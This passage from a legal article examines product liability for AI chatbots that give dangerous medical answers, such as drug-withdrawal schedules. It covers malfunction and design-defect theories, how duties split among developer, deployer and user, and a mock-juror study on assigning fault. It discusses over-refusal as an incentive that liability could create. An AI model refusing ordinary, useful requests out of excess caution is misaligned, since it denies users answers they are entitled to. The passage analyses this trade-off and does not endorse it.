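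A plaintiff could try to avoid the risk-utility test by arguing that the chatbot malfunctioned. On one reading of the Third Restatement, a malfunction is any departure from what the manufacturer plainly intended. An airbag that deploys exactly as specified has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. But developers often define AI safety measures by their results, such as "do not write withdrawal schedules". Every schedule the chatbot writes would then be a malfunction, so adding a safeguard could expose a company to this argument, however carefully it built the safeguard.

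A company whose checker caught 90% of schedule requests could therefore be strictly liable for the other 10%. A company with no checker would face only the design-defect test, so the law would penalize the safer product.

One proposed way to avoid penalizing safeguards is to return to section 402A of the Second Restatement and read it as a promise that products will not perform more dangerously than consumers expect. People who know that a safeguard is imperfect do not expect it to catch everything, so a single failure would not automatically be a malfunction. The worry about penalizing safeguards is reasonable, but this solution relies heavily on warnings. A company could publish a poor catch rate and argue that nobody had expected anything better. It would be simpler for courts to treat a checker's known error rate as part of its design and ask whether a better design was feasible.

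Herbosch considers another way to reach strict liability, which is to treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect. Bad data might count as one if the "product" is only the finished model, because the data then resembles a material used in manufacturing. If the product includes the training process, the data is part of the design. He thinks which definition is right depends on the circumstances, and he acknowledges that no established case law treats training data as a manufacturing defect.

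The manufacturing-defect theory fits a model whose developer accidentally trained it on a corrupted drug database. It doesn't fit the lamotrigine case well, because the chatbot's main mistake was not asking about valproate, and nothing suggests that bad data caused this. Corrupted training data would also affect every copy of the model, whereas a manufacturing defect normally affects one unit or batch. Even if the theory succeeded, it would give the company a reason to clean its data, but it wouldn't establish that the chatbot should have refused.

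### Objections to a duty to refuse

Developers can object that nobody can point to the line of code that caused a wrong answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts don't need to understand how a model works internally, just as they don't need neuroscience to judge a human error. They can look at the company's policies, its release decisions and the overall rate of accidents. The objection is especially weak for a missing refusal because the plaintiff has identified a specific feature that the company left out, though she still has to show that the feature would have worked.

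Hindsight is a more serious problem, because after an injury almost any error looks like one the company should have tested for. Herbosch stresses that a wrong answer is not a defect in itself, and that testing for every possible situation may be impossible or too expensive. But a company can predict that people will ask how to stop taking prescription drugs, even if it couldn't have predicted this woman's message.

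A plaintiff could also define the task so narrowly that the chatbot looks much worse than it is. For example, it might get 40% of all withdrawal schedules wrong, but 90% wrong when the user takes both lamotrigine and valproate but mentions only one. Jurors should therefore judge the chatbot on a category that the company could reasonably have defined and tested before release, such as withdrawal schedules for prescription drugs.

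Ramakrishnan argues that treating a model like a careless employee is difficult because no obvious standard exists for its performance. A court could compare it with a doctor, with other chatbots, or only with models of similar size. The risk-utility test mostly avoids this problem because it compares the same chatbot with and without a safeguard. Developers who argue that they cannot police the uses of a general tool have their strongest case when a user disguises her request. The argument is weak when she asks for a schedule outright, since the company already sorts requests to find those about weapons.

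The most convincing objection is that developers will make their systems refuse too much. A person injured by a wrong answer can sue, but someone denied a useful one usually can't. In the schedule-rule example, the company might have to pay for the $90,000 of harm from wrong schedules, while its users bear most of the $30,800 loss from withheld answers. Ramakrishnan similarly objects that broad strict liability could lead developers to withhold useful functions, because much of the benefit goes to other people.

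The risk-utility test partly corrects this by requiring jurors to consider the answers lost to refusals. But a cautious company may still refuse more than the law requires, because it can't predict what a jury will decide. Courts could reduce that uncertainty by limiting the duty to tasks where errors can cause serious injury, and by ruling that a system meets the duty if it gives a referral along with facts that are safe to share.

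### Dividing the duty between developer, deployer and user

When one company trains the model and runs the chatbot, it is responsible for both. Otherwise, Sharkey would look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most easily. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian claimed that Lyft's app was dangerous because it made drivers look away from the road. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk.

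Applied to a missing refusal, the principle suggests a division like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, general tests and built-in controls | Test common dangerous uses, provide a way to block them, and tell deployers what it has not tested |
| Deployer | The app's purpose, instructions and users | Test the app in its own setting, turn on the blocks, and arrange referrals |
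| User | Facts about her own health | Answer the chatbot's questions truthfully and follow specific warnings |

A pharmacy that builds an app for patients on a bare model should usually decide whether the app may write schedules, because the pharmacy chose the audience. The model's developer would share the blame if it had hidden poor test results or offered no practical way to block requests for schedules.

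Developers can't always avoid liability by calling themselves component suppliers. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a manufacturer made turbines without asbestos, but another company's parts later exposed workers to it. The Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn, partly because it would often be better placed to warn than the parts maker. Because the case concerned warnings, it supports a duty to tell deployers about a model's known limits more directly than a duty to build refusals.

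At the other extreme, product liability can reach every commercial seller in the chain. Ramakrishnan worries about a hobbyist who downloads a free model and puts it in an app. If courts extended product liability to developers who release models without a commercial motive, the hobbyist might become liable for the model's defects too. Negligence would handle this better, since a hobbyist can't reasonably be expected to run the tests that a large developer can.

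### How mock jurors divided the blame

Jurors may not divide fault according to who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 people in the United States assigned fault in four invented cases, each involving AI and an accidental loss of $100,000. Each participant judged two cases, first dividing the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

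Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system at least once, in a total of 97 judgments. In 73% of those judgments, when participants could no longer blame the system, they gave at least part of its share to the victim or user instead of assigning it all to the company.

That figure may overstate the shift. Suppose a juror first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Removing the AI system's share and scaling up the others proportionally gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, so the victim and user together gain about 8 points without any change in how the juror compares them with the company. After allowing for this effect, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift toward the victim or user in 27% of the judgments.

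The case closest to the lamotrigine example involved a man who wanted to lose weight. A friend gave him a diet plan from an AI system, with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The friend also suggested a weekly 24-hour fast. The man had a kidney condition but ignored the warning, and the fasting put him in the hospital. After the researchers had ruled out blaming the AI system, participants assigned him an average of 64.3% of the fault. In states that deny compensation to anyone at least 50% at fault, he would receive no compensation if a jury agreed.

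This suggests that a specific warning can shift much of the blame to the person who ignores it. It is weaker evidence about bad AI advice, because the researchers made the diet plan safe and attributed the injury to the fast. The woman with epilepsy also received no such warning, and the mistake was in the chatbot's own schedule. But she is both the user and the victim, so any blame that jurors shifted to her in either role would reduce her award.

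Finally, the researchers taught participants how fault percentages affect compensation. Some learned rules with a cutoff, such as the 50% bar, and others learned rules without one. A calculator showed them the financial result as they entered their numbers. Only 10 of 258 judgments under the cutoff rules crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose letting victims collect their full award from any careless deployer or user. They think jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to help a victim get paid, but acknowledge that the proposal wouldn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim.

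The study is a limited guide to real trials. Participants were online workers with at least a bachelor's degree who read one-paragraph stories without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. The researchers also treated the developer and deployer as one company, because two corporations can divide liability by contract. But such a contract doesn't protect an injured person if the deployer cannot pay.

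Most importantly, participants judged whether each party had been careless, not whether a product's design was defective. In a case about an AI system that deleted a store's business records, they read that the company could easily have made the system ask for consent first, but nobody asked them to weigh the cost or drawbacks of that change. The weight-loss case mentioned no safer design, but one participant thought of one. This person first put all the fault on the man with the kidney condition, then moved 10% to the company, reasoning that it could have trained the AI to ask about existing health problems.
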